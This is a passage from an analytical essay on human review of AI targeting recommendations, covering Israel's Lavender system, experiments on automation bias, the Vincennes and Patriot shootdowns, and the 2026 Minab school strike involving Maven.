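Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but the error rate probably did not stay at 10 percent. The sample measured accuracy at the threshold in force at the time, and a lower threshold normally admits more errors. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days with too few, officers attacked people with lower scores. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system flagged police officers and civil defense workers. The sample also tested for affiliation with Hamas, which does not make someone a fighter.

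B.'s account also suggests that volume alone did not limit each check to 20 seconds. B. handled "dozens" of targets a day, and even 90 checks of that length would take only half an hour. The procedure did not require longer checks, although an eight-hour shift would have allowed more than five minutes for each of 90 targets if B. had no other duties.

The Post's later account gives a wider range, from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from either system. About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting center around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at any time and half of those vetted targets, they could supply 1,200 hours of review a day, or nearly three hours for each of the 430 targets struck. The time per struck target would be lower in practice, because they also had to vet targets that nobody struck. Still, at 1,200 hours a day, they could have spent half an hour on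 every name on Lavender's list in a little over two weeks.

The Post's sources describe commanders relaxing the rules. The military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without any confirmation. Another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male, which supports Abraham's account. Senior commanders also could not tell whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so they could not know which ones needed a closer look.

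The Israeli military rejects much of this. It told Abraham that it has no such kill list, that its software only assists officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It told the Post that the tools had made the process more accurate and reduced harm to civilians. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defense institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, but judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Sylvia (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. The denial and the testimony could both be partly true, since officers may skip verification that the army's rules require.

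Citing the Post, Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of checks lasting seconds were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Post's reporting supports the second claim much better than the first. Its range of three minutes to five hours conflicts with 20 seconds as a general description, but it also reports attacks that nobody had corroborated. If commanders accepted a 10 percent error rate for junior militants, that would explain why a check lasting seconds seemed sufficient. One of Abraham's sources defended the policy by saying that a junior militant did not justify the staff time.

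Commanders also made some decisions in bulk. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that an order called "Collateral Damage 5" authorized strikes on every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said the limit for a junior militant was 15 or 20 in the first weeks and fell to five for a time. With an order like this, commanders weigh military gain against civilian lives once for thousands of homes, and the officer who handles a particular home only has to confirm that the estimate is within the limit. Experts in international law told +972 Magazine that the carnage resulted from human decisions.

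The estimates could be crude. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, analysts counted the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and divided by the number of people who normally lived in the district. The program showed a green light if occupancy was 25 percent or less. A building that usually housed 40 people could get a green light with ten still inside, or with all 40 if its neighbors had left. The count also missed young children and anyone whose phone had run out of power. A soldier told the Post that calling residents to see who was home would have been more accurate but taken far longer.

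### When speed is worth its cost

Militaries have serious reasons to want speed. A mobile rocket launcher may fire and drive away within minutes, and if review takes longer than that, its next rockets can kill people. An enemy that finds targets faster can also destroy an army's guns before they fire. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. B. preferred the machine for a reason other than speed, trusting a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

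These arguments apply only where delay is harmful. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, distinguish an inherent shortage of time from an induced one. The shortage is inherent when responding to a nuclear missile, which typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. In Gaza, according to the press investigations, superiors induced the shortage by pressing people to keep up with the software.

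A rough comparison shows when more review is worth the wait. Let *e* be the share of proposed targets that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the extra review would catch, and *m* the chance that a genuine target escapes in the meantime. *H* is the harm of hitting a wrong target and *V* the value of hitting a right one. The review is worthwhile if:

e × c × H > (1 − e) × m × V

If the error rate is 10 percent, review catches half the errors, and a wrong strike does as much harm as a correct one does good, waiting for the review is worthwhile as long as the target's chance of escaping is below about 6 percent. If a wrong strike is five times as bad, the limit rises to about 28 percent. A launcher that is packing up to leave has a chance of escape above either limit, while an ammunition depot or a tunnel will almost certainly still be there in half an hour.

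Some fixed targets are urgent too. Aircraft parked at a base on the first night of a war may be gone by morning, and radars that survive can guide missiles at the attacker's pilots. But staff can review such targets before the war and use the last minutes to check for changes. Early review could also help in a hypothetical case from War on the Rocks, in which an enemy commander in secret ceasefire talks is about to move. The chance to strike may last minutes, but the talks took months to set up, so a headquarters that knew of them could have decided in advance whether it wanted the commander dead.

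Most of Lavender's targets were not urgent in this sense. A suspected junior militant who slept at home could be there the next night too. Analysts could have spent days establishing whether he was a militant, and only the last check, on who was in the building, had to happen quickly. Another of Abraham's sources said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. If the military could stop these strikes to save bombs, it could probably have delayed most of them by half an hour for an analyst to review the target.

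## How people respond to machine advice

Extra review time helps only if the reviewer uses it to question the recommendation. People make two opposite errors with machine advice. One is automation bias, or overreliance on the machine. An officer might approve a strike on a clinic that the software has labeled a command post, despite the ambulances in the picture. The other is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that it would have been better to follow, as when an officer dismisses a correct detection and a rocket launcher escapes.

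Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. For example, software that draws boxes around launchers in video will leave a launcher unmarked if its confidence in the detection is below a set threshold. An analyst who would have recognized the launcher, but didn't look because there was no box, has made an error of omission. Such errors are hard to study in the field because there is no record of a recommendation the software never made.

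A single mistake doesn't prove either bias. Suppose a system is right 95 percent of the time and the reviewer knows nothing else about the targets. If most of the targets are worth striking, the reviewer's best policy is to accept every recommendation, even though that means approving every wrong target. Training on automation bias would not help this reviewer, who lacks information. The term applies only when the reviewer had some reason for doubt or could easily have looked for one.

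### Why one person can make both errors

People's trust in software changes with experience. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. Earlier research discussed in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) found that people often use an algorithm less after they see it make a mistake. An analyst might therefore stop checking recommendations during a month of good results, approve a bad target, and then reject sound recommendations for a week after learning of the mistake.

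A person who cannot tell good advice from bad can make both errors, accepting wrong recommendations and rejecting right ones. For example, an analyst who accepts 80 percent of recommendations regardless of their quality will accept 80 percent of the wrong ones and reject 20 percent of the right ones. After a warning to be more careful, the analyst might accept only 60 percent of the wrong ones but reject 40 percent of the right ones. Only more information or skill would reduce both errors.

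Kahn and colleagues reason that strong automation bias rules out strong algorithm aversion. That holds if an analyst trusts the software equally on every task, but trust can vary by task. The same analyst might accept whatever the software detects in a desert and distrust everything it detects in a town.

### The West Point experiment

The best evidence on future officers comes from an experiment that Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and their colleagues ran in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They took the design from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. In that survey, people who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. The team compared the cadets with the 702 survey respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

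Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wing and the shapes of its wingtip and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. An obstruction hid part of the aircraft, and in the harder rounds it completely covered one of the three features.

In most rounds, the participant gave an answer, received advice, and then kept or changed the answer. In about one round in nine, there was no advice and no chance to change the answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and the participant learned whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

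The main results cover AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" right advice, share of all rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The first two rows describe similar behavior. The first counts 20 cases in 516 rounds for the cadets and 143 in 1,592 for the civilians, but those totals include rounds where the advice was right and nobody could follow wrong advice. The second row leaves those rounds out and adjusts for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI. It is the more useful figure for judging a reviewer. Its margins of error are fairly wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, but do not overlap.

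The count in the third row probably doesn't show that algorithm aversion is far more common than automation bias, although Kahn and colleagues read it that way. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds of AI advice. The table has 516, so it must include nearly all of them, even those in which the cadet had already given the same answer as the AI and had no reason to change it. The count appears to treat these unchanged answers as rejections. If it didn't, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

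The result on wrong advice is more robust, but military training may not fully explain it. In the practice rounds, cadets classified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent, about what guessing between two answers would produce. People who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and shows no significant effect from them, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters because recognizing a wing shape requires no knowledge of technology. But the cadets had three more years to see chatbots make mistakes, which may have made them warier of machine advice.

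The cadets were more likely than the civilians to find AI exciting and also more likely to worry about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while more civilians agreed than disagreed.

The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Whether it was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues regard giving more weight to a tested adviser as good judgment, and outside the laboratory it usually would be. But in the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one, so the label misled the cadets who relied on it. An officer could make the same reasonable mistake by trusting a system in snow because it had passed its tests in the desert.

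The experiment's design limits what it shows about targeting in three ways. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using Maven may first learn of a target from the software. The advice was wrong about half the time, but the 2016 review suggests people become less watchful with a system that is nearly always right. Participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer, so the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

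The cadets were about 23 years old on average and had never commanded anyone in a war. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Other research they cite deals with attitudes. A 2025 experiment with US military personnel, for example, found that some military groups trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about its proper use. No published experiment appears to have tested how often serving officers accept wrong targeting advice.

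### The Wharton experiments

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, found that civilians followed wrong advice much more often. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in all, using seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10. Participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

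In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot, which they consulted on a little over half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its right answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

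Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a machine's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does the sum while the person still directs the reasoning. Shaw adds that human experts hesitate, qualify what they say and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to think. A staff officer's pause before answering can warn a commander in this way, but a fluent one-page brief gives no such warning.

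The figure of 79.8 percent overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, although it understates the effect on those who consulted the chatbot.

The second experiment gave 228 of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. They followed the faulty chatbot about as often as participants with unlimited time did (72.3 against 74.6 percent). They followed the correct chatbot less often (67.4 against 80.3 percent), though the time limit's effects on following faulty and correct advice did not differ significantly in statistical terms. With the chatbot available, their overall accuracy was 38.9 percent, against 51.9 percent for participants with unlimited time.

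The time limit had a worse effect on what people did after rejecting a wrong answer. Across all three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7 percent of the time. Under the time limit, that fell to 6.2 percent, and the share who rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one rose to 13.8 percent. An officer who refuses to bomb a misidentified building avoids the error without having to know what the building is, but one who rejects a plan for defending a bridge still needs a better plan, which is harder to find on a short deadline.

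Hurry also made the chatbot more useful. Under the time limit, people who used it at least twice got 71.3 percent right when it was correct and 12.1 percent when it was wrong. Participants got 32.6 percent right on a question without it. By those figures, using the chatbot pays if it is correct more than about 35 percent of the time:

0.35 × 71.3 + 0.65 × 12.1 ≈ 32.8

Without a time limit, the chatbot has to be correct about 44 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because people chose how often to use the chatbot, so frequent users may differ from the rest. Still, it suggests that an officer with seconds to act can reasonably rely on software that an officer with an hour should question.

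In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback helped more. Targeting staff have far stronger motives than 20 cents, but the immediate feedback would be difficult to reproduce because, after a strike, they may wait weeks to learn who was in the building, or never find out.

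The Wharton participants accepted wrong advice about 80 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the civilians in the aircraft task. This gap is much larger than the one between civilians and cadets, so the situation may matter more than who the reviewer is. The tasks differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the aircraft task notably made everyone answer before seeing the advice and gave them a guide for checking the aircraft's features. The Wharton participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question, and the 80 percent covers only those who chose to ask. Targeting staff who start from a machine's nomination also see the advice before making their own judgment, but they can check it as the cadets could if they have the image and know what to look for.

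### Counting a reviewer's errors

Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer approves half of the wrong ones and refuses 2 percent of the 950 right ones. That gives 25 wrongful strikes and 19 wrongly refused targets, or 44 errors, compared with 50 without review. If the reviewer refuses 3 percent of the right ones, the total rises to an average of 53.5. Review then causes more errors than it prevents, although it still halves the number of wrongful strikes.

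The last column of this table counts a wrongful strike as five times as costly as a wrongly refused target:

| | Wrongful strikes | Right targets refused | Total errors | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 50 | 250 |
| Review, 2% of right ones refused | 25 | 19 | 44 | 144 |
| Review, 3% of right ones refused | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 | 153.5 |

By total errors, the reviewer in the last row is worse than no reviewer, but by weighted cost this reviewer is nearly 40 percent better. With *H* again standing for the harm of a wrongful strike and *V* for the value of a correct one, review is worthwhile if:

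wrong ones caught × H > right ones refused × V

In the last row, review is worthwhile if 25 × H > 28.5 × V, which means a wrongful strike must be more than 1.14 times as bad as refusing a right target. If it is five times as bad, the reviewer could refuse up to 13 percent of the right targets before review stopped being worthwhile. Many refused targets, such as depots, are not lost, because an analyst can resubmit them the next day with a newer photograph.

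Review becomes less worthwhile as the software improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the same reviewer catches five and, at a 2 percent refusal rate, turns down about 20 of the 990 right ones. Total errors rise from 10 to about 25, and review is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is at least about four times as bad as a wrongly refused target. The reviewer may also catch fewer than half of the errors, since people tend to be less watchful with very accurate systems. A commander who thinks that killing a family is ten times as bad as missing a truck would still keep the reviewer, even though removing the reviewer would raise overall accuracy.

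Sometimes a person should not intervene. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of the F/A-18, a US Navy fighter. During a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, the flight computer sets the angle of the aircraft, and the Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because correcting the angle makes a crash more likely. Kahn argues, correctly, that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make the machine safer. But a catapult launch is a narrow task that the Navy has repeated many times, and the result is clear within seconds. A targeting system has to work in new terrain against an enemy trying to deceive it, and its mistakes may go unnoticed.

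When deciding whether to approve a strike, people also consider how much blame they expect for wrongly approving or wrongly rejecting it. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful action more than equally harmful inaction, which should make reviewers cautious about approving strikes. But a headquarters that judges its staff by the number of targets they produce, like the one +972 Magazine's sources described in Israel, pushes reviewers to approve them, because each refusal counts against the reviewer immediately and a wrongful strike may never be discovered.

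### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Writers on military AI draw opposite lessons from it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) calls automation bias a primary cause. In this account, the ship's Aegis combat system mislabeled the airliner as an Iranian fighter, and the crew believed the label despite evidence against it. Kahn and colleagues cite the same event as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output.

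The official inquiry supports neither version in full. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis did not decide what type of aircraft it was tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that identifying the aircraft was still a matter for human judgment, and that the sensors gave no clear sign that it was not an F-14 fighter.

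The label came from a sailor whose equipment sent radio queries to aircraft and received coded replies from their transponders. The airliner was sending an ordinary civilian code, but the equipment also picked up a single military reply, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The sailor had set the equipment to listen at the range of Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, and the setting did not follow the airliner automatically as it flew away. The military reply may well have come from an aircraft on the ground there. The sailor announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system.

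Crootof's account fits part of what happened next. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, wrote that the entry created a "positive, authoritative identification", and the air defense team was convinced from then on. The entry was a person's guess, but on the screen it looked like any other piece of data. However, the crew also heard "F-14" over the ship's internal voice circuits, so the inquiry can't show whether they trusted the display or their shipmate.

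Kahn and colleagues' account fits the altitude reports better. The ship's data tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily from takeoff until the missiles hit. Yet one crew member repeatedly reported, eventually yelling, that it was descending toward the ship. The captain's chief adviser on air defense passed this on without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

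"Algorithm aversion" is a poor description of this mistake, because ignoring a screen is different from judging that the machine is unreliable. The Navy sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist to study the crew, and they suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure that an attack is coming may misperceive information that contradicts that expectation. The crew had many reasons to expect an attack. They were already fighting Iranian gunboats, intelligence had warned of an assault over the July 4 weekend, and the aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. It had also taken off 27 minutes late, so it did not match the airline timetable.

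The captain used his own judgment. He had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited, even though his adviser wanted to engage. Crist estimated that he then had less than a minute to make the final decision. He was focused on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him couldn't show an aircraft's altitude in real time. He had the authority to refuse, but he lacked time, and people he trusted were giving him wrong information.

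The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report was decisive. He also doubted that the F-14 label had changed the outcome, because without it the aircraft would have kept its earlier designation, "unidentified assumed hostile". If he was right, a default that people had chosen in advance contributed more to the shooting down of the airliner than anyone's trust or distrust of a computer.

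The military was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution, but its findings on the flight path are credible because they contradict both the crew and Crowe's first statement. Crowe had told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, and the inquiry found that it was climbing inside it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe's verdict that Aegis "performed as designed" is less reassuring, because a system can do that and still make the most important number hard to see. When Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci released the findings, he announced changes to the displays that show approaching targets, as the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

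### The Patriot shootdowns

Two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are closer to automation bias. On March 23, a US Army battery using Patriot, the Army's main air defense missile system, shot down a British Tornado jet and killed its two crew. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

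The crews had little time and little other information, so "bias" may be too harsh a word for the individual operators' actions. Their training made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which hesitating could get them killed. But in 2003 coalition aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a low rate of misclassification seriously endangered friendly pilots, and crews that had learned to trust the label were unlikely to catch the errors.

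## What happened at Minab, and what the Somalia data show

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. US military records still listed the building as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, long after it had become a school. Unlike the Patriot crews, who had seconds to question a wrong label, the military had years to correct this one.

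Satellite images show the building's history. But the Pentagon has not published its investigation, so nearly everything known about the decisions inside the US military comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN and other news organizations.

### How the record went out of date

In 2013 the school and the Guard's base were parts of one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg's analysis of commercial images, published in September in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, indicates that builders had finished the walls by 2017. An image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground.

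An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in a digital tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an earlier Bloomberg report. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets, and the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

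MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described MIDB's deficiencies as long-standing. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Pentagon doctrine also describes MIDB as the national database for no-strike lists. An officer who checked the Minab target against the no-strike list would therefore have relied on the same database that contained the error.

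Old records were a known problem. In the mid-2010s some targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there, partly because they had to collect new images and other intelligence.

### From the database to the strike

Before the war with Iran, analysts updated intelligence on mobile and higher-threat sites first and did not finish the list, which left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old.

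The Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts for records that needed checking, and adding a site with such a record to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to the Bulgarian article *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*. Three people told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the warnings. Two of them attributed this to "expediency" in the rush to provide targets, Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*.

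An alert means only that a record is old, and most old records of military bases are probably still right. If a large share of the targets had alerts, the school would not have stood out. But checking the flagged targets need not have taken a year. If 400 of the first day's 1,000 targets had alerts, and comparing each with recent images took half an hour, the work would take 200 hours. Nine teams working around the clock could finish it in a day. Commanders could also have postponed the flagged targets. They wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before Iran could respond, which is a good reason to hurry an attack on boats and missile crews, but a much weaker reason to hurry an attack on a building.

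The officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault shortened the time for finalizing targets. The Guard's navy was a high priority for US Central Command (Centcom). The Minab site was entered into Maven with other potential targets, still under its old classification, and became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing a list of recommended targets, which includes assessing how each one fits the operation's aims, used to take staff hours, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

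Further checks could have caught the mistake. Joint doctrine treats target vetting as an "optional process" once a command has assembled its list. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip vetting for the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but whether it ordered vetting remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

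Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. These specialists map where civilians live and work, and suggest ways to strike that are less dangerous to them. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's team from ten people to one, and the officials said commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. At half an hour per target, the one remaining specialist would have needed more than 60 eight-hour days to review 1,000 targets. The officials were not sure that a review would have raised doubts about Minab.

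The missiles hit in the first few hours of the war, as parents were hurrying to take their children home from the school, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş* puts the two hits 40 minutes apart.

### How many people died

The counts differ even among Iranian sources. The local prosecutor's office reported 156 dead, including 120 children. State media reported at least 175 dead in March and later 182, of whom 168 were children and 14 were adults. The later state media count has 48 more children than the prosecutor's but 22 fewer adults, so added names alone can't explain the difference.

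American news organizations have published a similar range. In March, Michigan Public (2026) carried an NPR report of at least 165 civilian deaths. Bloomberg reported in June that nearly 200 people had died, including an estimated 120 children, and in September that more than 150 had died, including at least 123 children. Any of these counts makes Minab one of the deadliest American errors in decades.

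### The unpublished investigation

By early March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to a US official quoted by NPR. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, then appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to run a formal investigation. The general submitted a report in April, and Centcom has held it since. An official told CNN that the report was delayed because failures going back years and involving several layers of the system had to be examined.

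Cohen also reports that analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, almost always review all the relevant images and intelligence after a notable strike, but that nobody had ordered this review for Minab as of early July. A US official said the formal investigation replaced the review and that the two could not run together, but one of Cohen's sources disagreed. Centcom restricted access to the interviews with those involved, although commanders still striking Iran could have used them to avoid similar mistakes.

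In September the officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon still called it ongoing. By December 5, 2026, the Pentagon had not released the findings. A different report from the same war reached the press, but it concerns an Iranian attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait (CBS News, *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*).

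Public statements by US leaders have been much less definite than the reported findings. President Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but he doubted anyone would ever establish what happened. Cooper told Congress that the school stood on an active Guard missile base, according to Yeniçağ. The satellite images show a wall between the school and the base next door, though the base itself may well have been active. A United Nations mission concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

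### People, Maven, or both

Early accounts disagreed about what the military had meant to hit. One person told The Washington Post that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and could not rule out that the missiles had been aimed at it and missed. Later reports mostly agree that the building itself was on the target list under an outdated military classification.

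In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people for the error, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). They said the military used AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas Minab was a "deliberate" target, which staff select in advance. It probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings. That is plausible for a system that searches the internet, but a system that relied only on MIDB would have repeated the error.

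Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes that included overreliance on Maven. They said some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why. If the officials are right, staff who missed the outdated label because Maven had not flagged it made an error of omission.

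Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The function may prevent another strike like the one at Minab, but it also gives staff more reason to assume that a target with no flag is safe to strike, so they may do less checking themselves.

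The March and September accounts are compatible. People left the wrong classification in the database, and reliance on Maven may have made others less likely to catch it. The claim that commanders bypassed alerts is harder to reconcile with the claim that staff waited for Maven to raise some. The public reports do not settle this, but the alerts may have appeared in one system while many of the staff worked in another, or senior officers may have dismissed them before the list reached everyone else.

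They also do not establish Maven's exact role. Pentagon officials have spoken on the record about its use in the campaign, but the claim that it processed this particular target comes from the anonymous officials. No public account shows that its software discovered the building or first proposed it as a target, and the site's old military classification suggests otherwise. It is unclear whether the first-day "recommendation" was the software's ranking or the choice of planners using it. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if accurate, those reports do not show that the school was among them.

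### Which failures depended on AI

The table compares each reported failure with the four conditions for effective review: information, time, skill and authority. The last column is a judgment about what would probably have happened without AI.

| Failure | Evidence | Missing condition | Likely without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database kept the old classification | Satellite images and officials' accounts | Information | Yes |
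| The 2019 remark stayed in a separate tool | Anonymous officials | Information | Yes |
| Commanders bypassed the alerts | Anonymous sources | Time, partly by choice | Yes |
| Staff had to finalize 1,000 targets quickly | Target count is public; the rest is from officials | Time | Less likely at this scale |
| Staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Anonymous officials | Skill | No |
| No civilian harm specialist reviewed the site | Anonymous officials | Information and skill | Yes |

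Skill includes knowing how the software tends to fail, so the misplaced trust in Maven counts as a lack of skill. Authority is harder to judge. The commanders who bypassed the alerts could apparently have held the target back, although they were under pressure from the White House. The analyst was able to record a doubt in 2019, but it isn't clear whether they could have changed the database or blocked the target.

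The effect of scale is the most uncertain, since CSIS and Katrina Manson disagree about how much Maven contributed to the first day's total strikes. A military that could strike only 100 places on the first day might still have chosen Minab, since the Guard's navy was a priority. The hours that staff used to spend on target lists would have helped only if somebody had used them to look at a recent image. On the public evidence, the strike could well have happened without AI, and AI made it somewhat less likely that anyone would notice the mistake.

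### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether AI support raises or lowers civilian harm over a whole campaign. The closest thing to a test is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Somalia by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm. It compares US strikes in the country before and after December 2017, when, according to Manson, Project Maven's image recognition arrived at Baledogle air base. US special forces stationed at the base were fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group.

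Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the study's figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

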